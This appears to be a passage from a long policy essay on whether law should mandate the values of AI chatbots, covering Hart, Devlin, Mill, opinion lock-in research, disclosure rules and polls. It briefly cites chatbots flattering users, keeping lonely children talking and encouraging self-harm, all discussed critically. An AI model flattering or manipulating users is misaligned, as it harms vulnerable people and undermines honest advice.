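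H.L.A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, replied to Devlin in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963). He accepted that every society needs some shared morality, but denied that a society is identical with its current morality and is destroyed when that morality changes. Devlin had thought that a lawmaker should look for the common belief rather than the true one. Hart thought people could be wrong to enforce a moral belief even if almost everyone held it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about apartheid South Africa. Stricter enforcement of its racist rules might have prolonged that society, but this would not have given anyone a right to prolong it.

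Hart did think people need a minimum of common rules to live together safely, covering violence, honesty, promise-keeping, fair dealing and property. A ban on chatbots that defraud buyers falls under these rules and needs no opinion poll to justify it. But if 95% of the public supported a law requiring every chatbot to be patriotic, on Hart's view its sponsors would still have to say whom an unpatriotic answer harms. Public agreement could be one condition for a mandate, but it couldn't justify one by itself.

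Hart's reply has not ended the debate. *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited* reports that in a 2013 journal issue marking the fiftieth anniversary of Hart's book, well over half of the contributors thought Devlin had the better argument. The two men were fairly close on the role of majority opinion, since neither thought it was enough. *Justice After Identity* (2026) takes a similar view of AI, treating human preferences as evidence about how a system should behave but not as the final standard, because they can be prejudiced or uninformed.

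### Mill's argument and a product's speech

Hart's approach comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others. Mill gave four reasons for leaving opinions free, and ICLE rests much of its 2026 comment on them. An opinion that a government suppresses may be true, or it may be false but still contain part of the truth. Even when the official opinion is entirely true, people who never hear it challenged won't understand the reasons for it, and in time they will repeat it as dogma.

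The first of these repeats the worry about an evaluator who would have certified leeches for fever, and it applies to modern medicine too. In the early 1980s, most doctors doubted two Australian researchers who said a bacterium caused stomach ulcers, but the researchers were right.

An obvious objection is that a chatbot has no opinions to suppress. Mill's argument mostly concerns the audience, though. He thought that silencing an opinion robs the people who disagree with it even more than the people who hold it, so it makes little difference whether the speaker has any interest in speaking. Other differences between a product and a pamphleteer matter more:

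- Mill treated trade as a social act and accepted public control to prevent fraud. He also thought the state could make sellers label poisons.
- He applied his principle only to people "in the maturity of their faculties", which leaves out the children whom Adam's Law protects.
- A rule on chatbots leaves people free to argue the opposite, so the public can still find and correct a mistake. This matters less as people get more of their arguments from chatbots.
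- Some rules suppress hardly any opinion. A chatbot that stops calling every short story wonderful has withheld very little that Mill wanted people to hear.

ICLE draws roughly the same line as Mill. It would let the FTC pursue concrete false marketing claims that affect what customers buy, but not decide whether a chatbot's individual answers are true or balanced. The FTC could bring a case against a company that falsely advertises a medical chatbot as tested by doctors, but not against one whose chatbot gives a disputed account of the minimum wage.

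For everything else, ICLE relies on competition and public criticism. Its example is Google, which quickly revised its chatbot after an outcry over ideologically charged false outputs. Those images were easy to see and share, but a tenant who is given the wrong notice period may never find out. ICLE also says that reasonable customers don't expect perfect accuracy, because the major developers warn them that answers may be wrong. These warnings are honest, but they leave users to verify the answers, and users often ask because they can't do that themselves.

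In R Street's submission, *RSI comment on FTC Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*, Purnell and Thierer (2026) compare chatbots to video games. A game may promote political values without announcing them, and players learn about them from reviews. Researchers likewise publish tests of political bias in chatbots, which users can consult before choosing one. The comparison is fair for political slant but weaker for factual advice, because hardly anyone relies on a game for decisions such as whether to take a medicine. FDD, a Washington think tank, argues in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI systems becomes a consumer-protection issue because people use them for financial, legal and medical questions.

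Companies are as fallible as legislatures, but if a mandate is mistaken, every company has to follow it. Mill's argument is therefore a strong reason to oppose uniform rules on open questions, provided that rival systems differ. It is a fairly weak reason to oppose rules on fraud, children or flattery.

### How a mandate could produce its own consent

People who favor persuasion expect citizens to judge a value for themselves. A value built into widely used systems could influence that judgment before anyone asks for it:

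1. A mandate makes developers favor a particular value when they train a model.
2. Millions of users meet that value in answers on many subjects.
3. Some users move toward it, partly because they take the answers for independent expertise.
4. Those users write new text and rate new answers, and developers train the next model on both.
5. A pollster then asks whether the public approves of the mandate. Some of the approval is now an effect of the mandate itself.

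Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model such a loop mathematically, but without a government. In their model, an AI system and a group of users estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user keeps making her own imperfect measurements. The system combines everyone's current beliefs and broadcasts the result, which each user treats as new evidence. Because the broadcast already includes her own belief, she counts her evidence twice. The system then learns from her inflated confidence and passes it on.

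Let λ₁ be the weight the system gives to each user's belief, λ₂ the weight each user gives to the system's, and N − 1 the number of users. Each round trip between the users and the system multiplies the recycled confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this number is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth, but if it is more than 1, the recycled confidence outgrows the new evidence and the group settles confidently on a false answer. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross this threshold, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Larger groups don't automatically cross it, since the system may give each user less weight as the number of users grows. The model leaves out fact-checking and anything the system learns independently of its users.

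Qiu and colleagues then simulated 100 people with a small language model. The simulated people began with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that was in fact summarizing the group's opinions. Their opinions clustered near one extreme on all four topics. But the simulated people had instructions about how much to trust the authority, and real people may be more stubborn.

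Evidence from actual users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analyzed a year of ChatGPT conversations from 167,062 people and measured the range of moral, political and religious concepts in their messages. The range narrowed over the year among GPT-4 users but widened among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and cheaper model. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three model updates the researchers could examine. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and aren't certain what caused the drops. People's messages to a chatbot are also only a rough guide to their beliefs.

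The entrenchment argument is therefore plausible but unproven, and nobody in this research tested a legal mandate. It also counts against leaving the choice to developers, because every step after the first works the same way when a company picks the value. Citizens who spend five years with a company's defaults may come to approve of them, even if the company has no political aims and only trains its model to please the average rater. *Justice After Identity* calls this danger "alignment-induced consensus" and notes that it may narrow the range of moral views people hold.

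Public opinion keeps changing while a legislature waits to consult it. The argument favors keeping AI systems different from one another. A uniform mandate would reduce those differences, but so would a market in which a few companies train similar models on similar data.

### Who inherits the power

Suppose Congress lets an agency penalize AI systems for hiding their "ideological objectives". One administration uses the power against a developer whose system softens crime statistics to avoid giving offense. Four years later, new appointees use the same unamended statute against a system that plays down climate change.

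Purnell and Thierer argue that this risk exists even when a rule only asks companies to be candid. To learn whether a company has disclosed its system's ideology honestly, officials would have to compare the stated ideology and the source code with the system's answers, and decide whether the system represents its declared views well enough. Purnell and Thierer predict that future administrations would "undoubtedly" use this power to police speech according to their own politics. They accuse the FTC of repeating the mistake it criticizes in Colorado, which they think wrongly required AI systems to incorporate an ideology. They believe a company that chooses an ideology for its own product is in an entirely different legal position.

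Purnell and Thierer's comment also complicates the idea of public consent. Companies generally can't build fifty versions of a model, so a restrictive rule in a large state can become the national standard. Purnell and Thierer mainly worry about the cost to business. But if California made the rule, Texans would also have to live with a value chosen by legislators they can't vote out, even if those legislators had thoroughly persuaded Californians.

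Groups with quite different politics have raised similar objections. TechFreedom, a technology-policy group, told the FTC that it could no more police bias in AI systems than in encyclopedias or cable news. Encyclopedias and cable news channels have promised customers fairness and balance, and the agency has left those promises alone because nobody can verify them objectively. EFF, a digital civil-liberties organization, joined Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future in opposing the FTC's effort, which EFF regards as ideological pressure on developers.

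"Undoubtedly" is too strong for a prediction, and the danger depends on how much discretion a rule gives officials. A hostile administration could do little with a ban on encouraging self-harm but a great deal with a ban on "ideological distortion". The danger also exists without legislation, since officials can pressure companies through government contracts or threats of investigation. A precise statute could restrain those officials. The capture argument is best understood as an objection to vague standards enforced by political appointees, and it would apply even if the public agreed with those standards.

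R Street and ICLE want a permanent limit on government, unlike people who want the public persuaded first. ICLE says the FTC should not become the arbiter of truth, and that objection would still apply if polls showed public support. Someone following Rawls or Devlin, by contrast, thinks public argument can change what the state may legitimately do.

### When the waiting should end

Waiting to legislate is also a choice, because it leaves the developers' current values in place. ICLE accepts that enforcing deception law does harm when it punishes harmless conduct and when it misses harmful conduct. If Waldron is right that voting is a fair way to settle disagreement, anyone who wants a legislature to hold off needs to explain what it should wait for.

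"Until the public agrees" is too vague because it doesn't specify which public, what share of it, or what wording people have to agree on. Devlin's jury suggests a more usable test, in which a legislature convenes randomly chosen panels, shows them particular chatbot replies and commits to acting if nearly every panel reaches the same verdict. Panels might well agree about a chatbot that praises a lonely child to keep her talking, but they would probably never agree on a neutral answer about abortion. Advocates of waiting should then admit that they want the state to stay out of that question for good, and defend that position.

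Under the entrenchment argument, a legislature could choose a different trigger and promise to act if the range of users' views fell by a set amount after model updates, since Qiu and colleagues found in their simulations that diversity shrinks before opinion locks in. However, opinions also narrow when people learn something, as they would if everyone stopped believing that vaccines cause autism. Better evidence would require randomized experiments, which Qiu and colleagues think the companies that run chatbots are well placed to conduct. Regulators might then depend on those companies for the findings that would trigger regulation. A fixed date for the legislature to reconsider the question is cruder, but a company can't postpone it by withholding data.

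## The case for mandating disclosure and procedure instead of values

A legislature that can't agree on what counts as flattery could make every developer publish its own definition, test its models against that definition and report the results. Supporters of such mandates object that companies now choose values in private, but they don't want officials to choose them instead.

Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a draft federal statute, would require developers of widely used language models to tell the public how they protect children, what a model does when a child is harming herself, whether they have given it a political bias, and how it answers when asked whether it is conscious. On all of these, "the law makes no normative declarations". Adam's Law, by contrast, forbids a companion chatbot from telling a child that it is conscious.

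### Agreement without a shared theory

Much of the theory behind this position comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) argues that law is possible among people who disagree about basic values because they often agree on a result and a narrow reason for it, and leave the deeper reasons alone. Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, three people can support the same law protecting endangered species, one out of duty to nature, another to keep ecosystems stable, and a third in the hope of new medicines.

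His best example is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people urged the members to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed on the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime, but nobody had evidence linking small changes in punishment to deterrence. The commission abandoned both theories, started from the average of past sentences, and gave specific reasons wherever it departed from that average.

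A disclosure rule could win support from people who disagree about values. A conservative who suspects a chatbot of progressive bias and a progressive who suspects it of serving advertisers can both want to read its hidden instructions. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) similarly suggested that AI policy scholars worried about near-term harms and those worried about long-term ones could cooperate on particular projects without settling their differences.

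Sunstein thought incomplete agreements also make defeat easier to bear, because the losers "lose a decision, but not the world". If a statute defined a neutral answer on abortion, one side would see the state reject its convictions. Requiring companies only to publish their approach would avoid this. He added that incomplete agreements suit questions on which moral views are still changing, because a complete theory would tie the law to the views held when it was adopted.

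Sunstein's argument, however, gives advocates of procedure less support than they need. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he described people who disagree about an abstraction and respond by moving to something more particular. A ban on encouraging a child to harm herself is at least as particular as a disclosure rule, and people with very different philosophies support it. The theory counts against vague wording. Sunstein noted that legislators often agree that regulation should be "reasonable" and leave others to work out what that means. California's rule on "excessive" praise likewise leaves others to work out what counts as excessive.

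He was also writing mainly about judges, who must decide many cases quickly and whom voters haven't authorized to remake society. He did not object to legislators invoking large moral theories. He also did not think agreement made a rule good. A law that barred people under twenty from working would be unjust even if everyone agreed on its meaning.

### Fair principles for people who disagree

Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, applied a related idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that the main task is to find fair principles that people could endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even if someone found that theory, evidence and reasoning probably wouldn't persuade everybody else, so building it into powerful systems would mean imposing it on them.

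Values could be drawn from an existing overlapping consensus, and Gabriel thought human rights were the strongest candidate. But he also found that while most people accept negative rights, such as the right not to suffer violence, these only rule actions out. Positive rights, such as a right to health care, would give designers more guidance on what a system should do, but fewer people accept them.

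Another approach uses Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. Gabriel expected them to choose safety and, more tentatively, opportunities for human control. Someone who didn't know whether she was Catholic or atheist would have good reason to reject a rule making every chatbot favor one of those views. She would probably also want to know which view a given chatbot favored, and she could find out under a disclosure rule.

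Gabriel warned that shared words can hide disagreement. He cited a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics, the largest share of them written by companies and other private bodies. The documents converged on five principles, including fairness and transparency, but differed widely over what the principles meant and how to apply them. A published specification with worked examples would reveal some of those differences. But Gabriel didn't want to leave every value open, and thought AI might need built-in limits against oppressive practices, even ones that a society widely supports.

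### Publishing a specification and keeping to it

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish model specifications, documents that state how a model should behave and which values take priority. A law could require developers to publish these specifications and penalize those whose models depart from them.

Such a law has to define which documents count. The *RISE Act of 2025*, a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the U.S. Congress that June, includes the system prompt, any "constitution" used in training, and the guidance developers give to human raters. That breadth is useful because post-training does much to shape a model's values. Publication is voluntary under the bill. It offers developers immunity from civil claims over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors use their products for clients. In return, developers must publish these documents and a model card, a technical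 summary of the model's data, tests and limits. They may redact trade secrets unrelated to safety if they justify each redaction in writing. A developer that fails to update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version loses its immunity if the failure causes harm.

These conditions concern what a developer publishes. The developer would keep its immunity even if a model departed from its specification, unless the developer had been reckless or had knowingly misled people.

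The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI pays more attention to what the specification contains. Companies that sign it agree to give the EU's AI Office a specification for each model that poses systemic risks. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, proposed criteria for judging these documents, which suggest what a breach might look like:

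- A company advertises its model's ability to work alone, but its specification has no principle on autonomy.
- A ban on helping people obtain weapons doesn't make clear whether the model may give general facts about them.
- The specification includes both "be honest" and "withhold dangerous information" without indicating which takes priority.
- The system prompt that the company submitted differs greatly from the one that outsiders have extracted from its product.

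These are Chan's interpretations, and the AI Office may read the code differently. He would require companies to resolve only the conflicts that significantly affect serious risks. OpenAI's specification has more than 30 principles, and even 30 make 435 pairs.

Deciding when a model has departed from an adequate specification is harder. A model's answers vary, so a developer that promises no flattery will sometimes break that promise. If the model flatters users in 1% of a million daily conversations, that is 10,000 failures a day. A sensible law would probably punish a developer for deliberately training a model against its own specification, or for discovering a persistent departure and neither fixing nor reporting it. OpenAI would have a good defense against the second offense, since it withdrew a GPT-4o update after noticing sycophancy that conflicted with the model's intended behavior.

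Anthropic has proposed requiring companies to confirm, before releasing a frontier model, that they have implemented their published development framework. A company could then be in violation if its confirmation was false, and investigators could check the confirmation against company records without judging millions of the model's replies.

Penalties for departing from a specification also reward companies for promising little. Suppose one developer promises that its model will never flatter users and fails 1% of the time, while another promises only that its model will be "warm and engaging" and it flatters them constantly. Only the first developer would be in breach. An early version of Anthropic's constitution told its model to choose the response that most encouraged "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that any response violated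 that. A legislature can require developers to state specifically how their models should handle flattery, but it then has to decide which other questions need specific answers.

### Disclosing facts instead of beliefs

Some opponents of federal accuracy rules still favor a good deal of disclosure. In July 2026, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw its proposal, including the part that would let a company avoid a deception charge by prominently disclosing its system's "ideological objectives". They objected that such a disclosure would force a company to profess a belief that it had put ideology above accuracy. They suggested three rules requiring purely factual disclosure, which they thought were more likely to survive a free-speech challenge.

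The simplest disclosure rule would require a model card, which would work like a nutrition label. Many developers already publish model cards, but in no standard form. A more ambitious rule would make companies disclose their system prompts. Since these prompts already exist, a company wouldn't have to write anything new or take a side in a dispute. The groups cited a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported at least some disclosure of system prompts.

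They would also consider requiring developers to report results on standard benchmarks, but not yet, because researchers keep finding that benchmarks measure something other than what their designers intended. For now, they suggest using benchmarks as evidence for claims that developers already choose to make. A company that advertised its chatbot as unusually truthful, for example, would need test results to support the claim.

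Disclosing system prompts is probably the most useful of these ideas, but also the easiest to evade. A developer that doesn't want to publish an instruction can train the behavior into the model instead. The RISE Act's wider definition would cover the documents used in that training. Requiring a company to hand over a document it has already written fits the groups' distinction between fact and belief fairly well, but requiring a company without a specification to write out its values is much closer to the compelled statement they oppose.

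### Certification by competing bodies

Companies could also seek certification from competing private bodies, as defenders of *Truthful AI* suggested. One certifier might test for caution about disputed facts and another for consistency with Catholic teaching. A company could legally operate without either label. It would be in breach if it used a label it hadn't earned, or kept using one after changing its model so that it no longer met the standard. A certifier would be in breach if it awarded the label without doing the tests.

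New York's kosher food laws show how a state can regulate a label without defining the value behind it. The state used to define "kosher" by Orthodox Jewish requirements. In *Commack Self-Service Kosher Meats v. Weiss* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down those provisions because they made the state take sides in a religious disagreement. New York then passed a law requiring sellers to disclose who certified their food as kosher, and the same court upheld it in 2012.

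Kosher certification has an old community behind it, and many customers know which certifiers they trust. AI certifiers would start without such a community. If developers pay for their own certification, they can choose the most lenient certifier, and customers may not know which labels mean much. The law could make certifiers publish their standards and the share of applicants they reject. That would help careful buyers such as hospitals more than it would help a teenager choosing a chatbot.

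### Letting users choose

A legislature could require developers to let users choose a system's values within legal limits. A writer might ask for blunt criticism of her stories, while a religious user might want moral advice from his own tradition. A developer would break the law if its system ignored the user's choice, if the developer hid or degraded options it disliked, or if a setting let the system do something illegal.

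Developers may find it hard to build a menu of values. Gabriel doubted that they could solve the technical problem of alignment first and then load whatever values they liked. Much of AI training rewards a system for maximizing a score, which resembles utilitarianism, and it may be harder to make such a system respect rights that it must not trade away. If so, the menu could include some moral outlooks that the system doesn't actually follow.

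Many users would never open the settings menu, so the default would apply to most conversations. Choice is also a poor remedy for sycophancy, because some people would choose to be flattered. Gabriel distinguished between an AI that follows a person's instructions and one that serves her interests, and a right to choose settings favors the first. That seems reasonable for most adults but not for the children whom Adam's Law protects. A church that built a chatbot for its members would object to having to offer an atheist setting, so a duty to offer such choices would make more sense for general-purpose assistants.

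### Deliberation whose result binds

*Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) describes a model called Public Constitutional AI, in which citizens' assemblies and other forms of public participation would draft the high-level principles that AI systems must obey. One reason to prefer this to polling, given by John Nelson in *Issues in Science and Technology*, is that people who have had time to learn about a technology and discuss it with others reach positions that are less likely to change suddenly.

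Suppose a randomly chosen assembly hears evidence for several weekends and votes that chatbots should tell children when their work has serious faults. Developers would break the law by training a children's chatbot to conceal those faults. The organizers could also break it by choosing an unrepresentative group or letting it hear only one side's experts. A government could break it by refusing to act on a result it disliked. Without duties on organizers and officials, a government could use the assembly to lend authority to a decision it had already made.

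Gabriel would also want people to still endorse a principle after seeing it in practice, so the assembly would need to meet again, perhaps after parents had watched their children use the stricter chatbot for a year.

### Whether procedure is neutral about values

Deciding what companies must disclose involves deciding what matters. U.S. Representative Don Beyer's bill, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, would have the FTC set rules for disclosing information about training data and algorithms. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it would cover models that pose significant risks to security, civil rights or public health, or that pass a threshold for users or computing power, but would exempt fully open-source models. On Chan's reading, the European code requires the most detail where a principle affects systemic risk, so a specification could include little about political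 slant that posed no such risk. In *AI Model Facts*, the venture capital firm a16z suspects that some proposals for disclosing copyrighted training material are really meant to influence copyright lawsuits.

The best reply is that requiring a company to answer a question restricts it much less than requiring a particular answer. A company that has to answer a question about its chatbot's political bias can still keep the bias. People can also support asking the same question for opposing reasons, as Sunstein would expect. That support has limits. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reports that technology companies want softer rules and consumer advocates want stricter ones. A procedural mandate can fairly be called more neutral than a value mandate, though it still involves values.

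A more serious objection is that a company can disclose bad values and still comply with the law. In July 2025, a draft of California's SB 53, a transparency law for the largest AI developers, required them to disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency. According to California Assembly staff, the draft did not require them to keep that ability, so a developer could have complied by answering "no". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects to the enacted law on the ground that "mere transparency is insufficient".

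Defenders of disclosure rules can reply that few companies would want to write that their chatbot aims to keep lonely children talking, and that one that did would give legislators and plaintiffs excellent evidence. But a company with good lawyers would describe the same aim as "supporting lasting engagement". Disclosure also works too slowly when the harm is grave. Few people would let a company sell a chatbot that encouraged suicide just because the company disclosed it.

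Most users also won't read a specification, but journalists, rivals and researchers can read it for them, and the AI Office has staff whose job includes reading the ones it receives. The RISE Act relies on professionals, who already have a duty to understand their tools. These readers are better at finding a suspicious instruction than at protecting a tenant from a wrong answer about his notice period when no instruction caused the error.

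Mulligan and Bamberger also warn that procedures companies run themselves can become "symbolic or ceremonial structures" that make a company's conduct look legitimate without serving the public. A firm could produce a polished risk assessment for a flattering chatbot and leave the chatbot unchanged. Mulligan and Bamberger want expert, active regulators and public participation throughout a system's development. Such regulators would probably notice an empty assessment, but they could not judge it empty without their own view of what the company should have done.

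### Where the position turns into the others

Most procedural proposals need a minimum list of banned conduct, and a legislature that adds one has mandated values for everything on it. Under Gabriel's trade-off, the legislature could keep the list short by including only harms that people with almost any moral outlook reject. Encouraging self-harm qualifies, but excessive praise probably doesn't, because people disagree about when praise becomes harmful. The list will tend to grow, though, because a legislator facing a grieving family will find it hard to explain why a new harm should stay off it.

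A law can also stop being purely procedural without banning anything. Chan thinks companies that sign the European code submit specifications so that the AI Office can judge whether their protections are appropriate. If officials can reject a specification because its principles are too weak, they are helping to choose the principles. Binding deliberation goes further and produces a value mandate written by citizens instead of legislators. That may give the mandate more authority, but it still binds people who disagree with it.

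Mandating disclosure and procedure without a minimum standard, a regulator's judgment or a binding vote is close to persuading the public first. Companies still choose the values while everyone else argues about them, but the public can see what those values are. A legislature could start this way and set a date to decide whether any harm justifies a ban, based on what the companies have disclosed. It would still have to decide about flattery then, but it would have several years of specifications and test results to consult.

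## How far people agree on what AI should value

American polls from 2025 and 2026 found that large majorities favored regulating AI. Surveys about how AI should behave found wide support for truthfulness and political balance, but they also found that people have different ideas of what truth requires and that on some topics balance itself offends people.

### Polls on regulation

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a typical question in February and March 2026, when it surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,330 adult citizens on whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. According to its *AI Topline*, 65% said too little, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. In a May poll of 1,002 registered voters, 80% said regulation should put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation, according to Fox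 News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*. The parties differed by only six points on that question.

People agree much less about who should regulate AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll in which 28% of voters chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Democrats are the most in favor of more regulation, but they are now more skeptical than Republicans of the federal government's ability to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. Pew surveyed 5,119 people in February 2026 for its *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026). A Democrat could want a law on chatbot honesty but not trust the current administration to enforce it.

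None of these questions was about what an AI system should value. Human control is the closest thing to an agreed value in the recent polls. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). That supports rules about shutting systems down, but it has little bearing on how a chatbot should discuss abortion.

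A University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults in summer 2025 came a little closer to measuring agreement on AI values. According to RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025), 79% supported government certification of AI models, and support was slightly higher among both Republicans and Democrats. But the proposal combined checks for biased decisions, security flaws and violations of regulations, so someone worried only about hackers could have supported it, much as a California legislator worried only about suicide could vote for the flattery clause.

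Pollsters have also asked whether free-speech principles should cover false and harmful political content made by AI, treating it as "autonomous speech" rather than the output of a tool people use. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* found that roughly 45% disagreed, well below the majorities who support regulation in general. The question's wording is complicated, so some respondents may not have understood what they were rejecting.

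### What people mean by truthfulness

Open-ended questions reveal more about values because respondents choose the words. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analyzed answers from 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries, who each wrote two to five sentences on the principles an AI model should always follow. About 49% asked for truthfulness, and fewer than 25% asked for any other single value. The most common objection, from 18%, was to systems that show bias or try to influence users' opinions.

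The 49% probably understates support for truthfulness, since respondents could write only a few sentences and nobody asked for an untruthful system. Those who explained what they meant by it wanted different things, which is a larger problem for a legislator. Some wanted expert consensus with sources, others wanted every side's account so they could decide for themselves, and a few wanted facts they thought political correctness suppressed.

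Suppose a user asks whether a common food additive causes cancer. A chatbot that cites the conclusions of health agencies would satisfy people who want expert consensus. People who want every side would expect the dissenting studies too, and people who suspect suppression might distrust the agencies altogether. A regulator enforcing a duty of truthfulness would have to favor one of these groups. Many respondents also asked AI to admit when it is uncertain. That looks like a better basis for a rule because all three groups can accept it. It also fits the proposal by Evans and colleagues to penalize overconfidence.

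People disagreed more openly about whether AI should seem human. Among the 15% who mentioned this, 57% wanted it and 33% didn't. One respondent asked for a chatbot that would validate their feelings, and another thought "a false compassion would go a long way". Some adults therefore want behavior that a strict rule on honesty or sycophancy would restrict. People also disagreed about safety restrictions, with 65% of those who mentioned them in favor and 23% against.

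These percentages are approximate because two people who independently sorted a sample of the answers into values reached only moderate agreement (a score of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If trained readers can't always tell which value a sentence expresses, an agency consulting the public would have similar trouble.

In 2023, Anthropic tried to turn public opinion into training rules in an exercise called *Collective Constitutional AI*. Working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, it invited about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for a chatbot and propose their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform that groups participants by how they vote. Two groups emerged, but they agreed on most statements. Anthropic built a "public constitution" from the statements that both groups supported and trained a model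 on it. About half of the ideas in the public constitution matched those in Anthropic's own, and the public version put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality.

Much of that consensus came from the method, which discarded statements that divided the groups. One would have put the needs of marginalized communities first, and another individual liberty above collective welfare. Leaving both out makes the document acceptable to more people, but users will still ask the model questions that involve these values, such as those about affirmative action and taxes.

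### Reactions to particular answers

A survey can avoid some of this ambiguity by showing people actual answers. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, with roughly a third of the participants in the United States. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where values matter. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's model specification, and people agreed with its ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and expressing uncertainty. Disagreement was mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

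The 80% is encouraging for OpenAI, but it measures agreement with one model's reading of the specification. That model had already learned from data about human preferences, which may have brought its rankings closer to people's. The sample also included only people who could read English. OpenAI changed its specification in response to some of the disagreements but set others aside, partly because people judging single answers couldn't see risks such as mass political manipulation.

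Participants in the same study also wrote and rated criteria for good answers. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, collected around 15,000 usable criteria for 986 prompts and found that some conflicted. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, participants asked both for no religious commentary and for relevant Islamic context. The researchers reduced the criteria to about four compatible ones per prompt and used them to score new answers. The higher-scoring answer won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, where chance would give 50%, and matched the crowd's averaged ranking about three-quarters of the time. People can therefore still disagree when their average preference looks fairly settled, and Hitzig and colleagues say there is no single correct way to combine their preferences.

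In a 2025 study of political slant, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that on 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw this slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats saw it in seven companies' models, though Republicans thought it was stronger. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, users trusted the answers more.

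*AI's Political Architecture*, Hall's Free Systems essay on a later round, adds that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers higher in quality when they perceived no slant. But Democrats and Republicans each rated answers slanted toward their own party higher than the other two groups did. A neutrality rule could draw on this shared dislike of slant, but officials would have to decide whose judgment to use when the parties disagree about how slanted an answer is.

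The most direct evidence on neutrality comes from Stray, Yang and colleagues (*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, 2026), who looked for answers that both sides of a dispute would approve of about equally. They call an answer neutral if no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less, and if the gap in approval between the two sides is as small as possible. In practice, they could compare only the answers they had generated.

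The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans online and covered 20 disputed issues, with prompts adapted from Reddit posts. Each participant stated a position on four issues and rated one answer on each. The "balanced" answers gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging reasonable disagreement. The table shows average approval, from 0 (strongly disapprove) to 1 (strongly approve).

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
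|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

People's approval fell surprisingly little when an answer presented both sides instead of only their own. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with people on both sides. People who disagree about gun control can evidently still agree on a decent answer about it, which weakens the claim that neutrality is too contested to define.

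On abortion, however, conservatives' approval fell by 26 points when they read a balanced answer instead of one that took their side. Liberals' approval fell by 14 points in the same comparison on moving police funding to social services. The balanced answers gave each side equal space, so these people disliked the presence of the other side. One participant wrote of school vouchers that there were "not two sides of this coin". Approval of 0.68 is also below a plain "agree", which counts as 0.75, so it is far from the near-unanimity that Devlin's jury would require. Ratings of a single answer don't show whether people would want balance after months of using a chatbot.

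Stray and colleagues chose disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and avoided disputes about facts, such as whether the climate is changing. A legislator could require balance on disputes about values, but an official would have to decide which disputes those are. Hall gives an example of how badly this sorting can go. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini answered that each individual should decide.

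### Public values and enforceable rules

John Nelson thinks societies already have much of the agreement they need. In Issues in Science and Technology, he uses Bozeman's term "public values" for goals that almost everyone in a political community endorses, even if they disagree about how to reach them. These goals appear in constitutions, major laws and court decisions, and they change slowly. In Bozeman's survey, over 80% of Americans supported privacy, access to health care and protection of minority interests.

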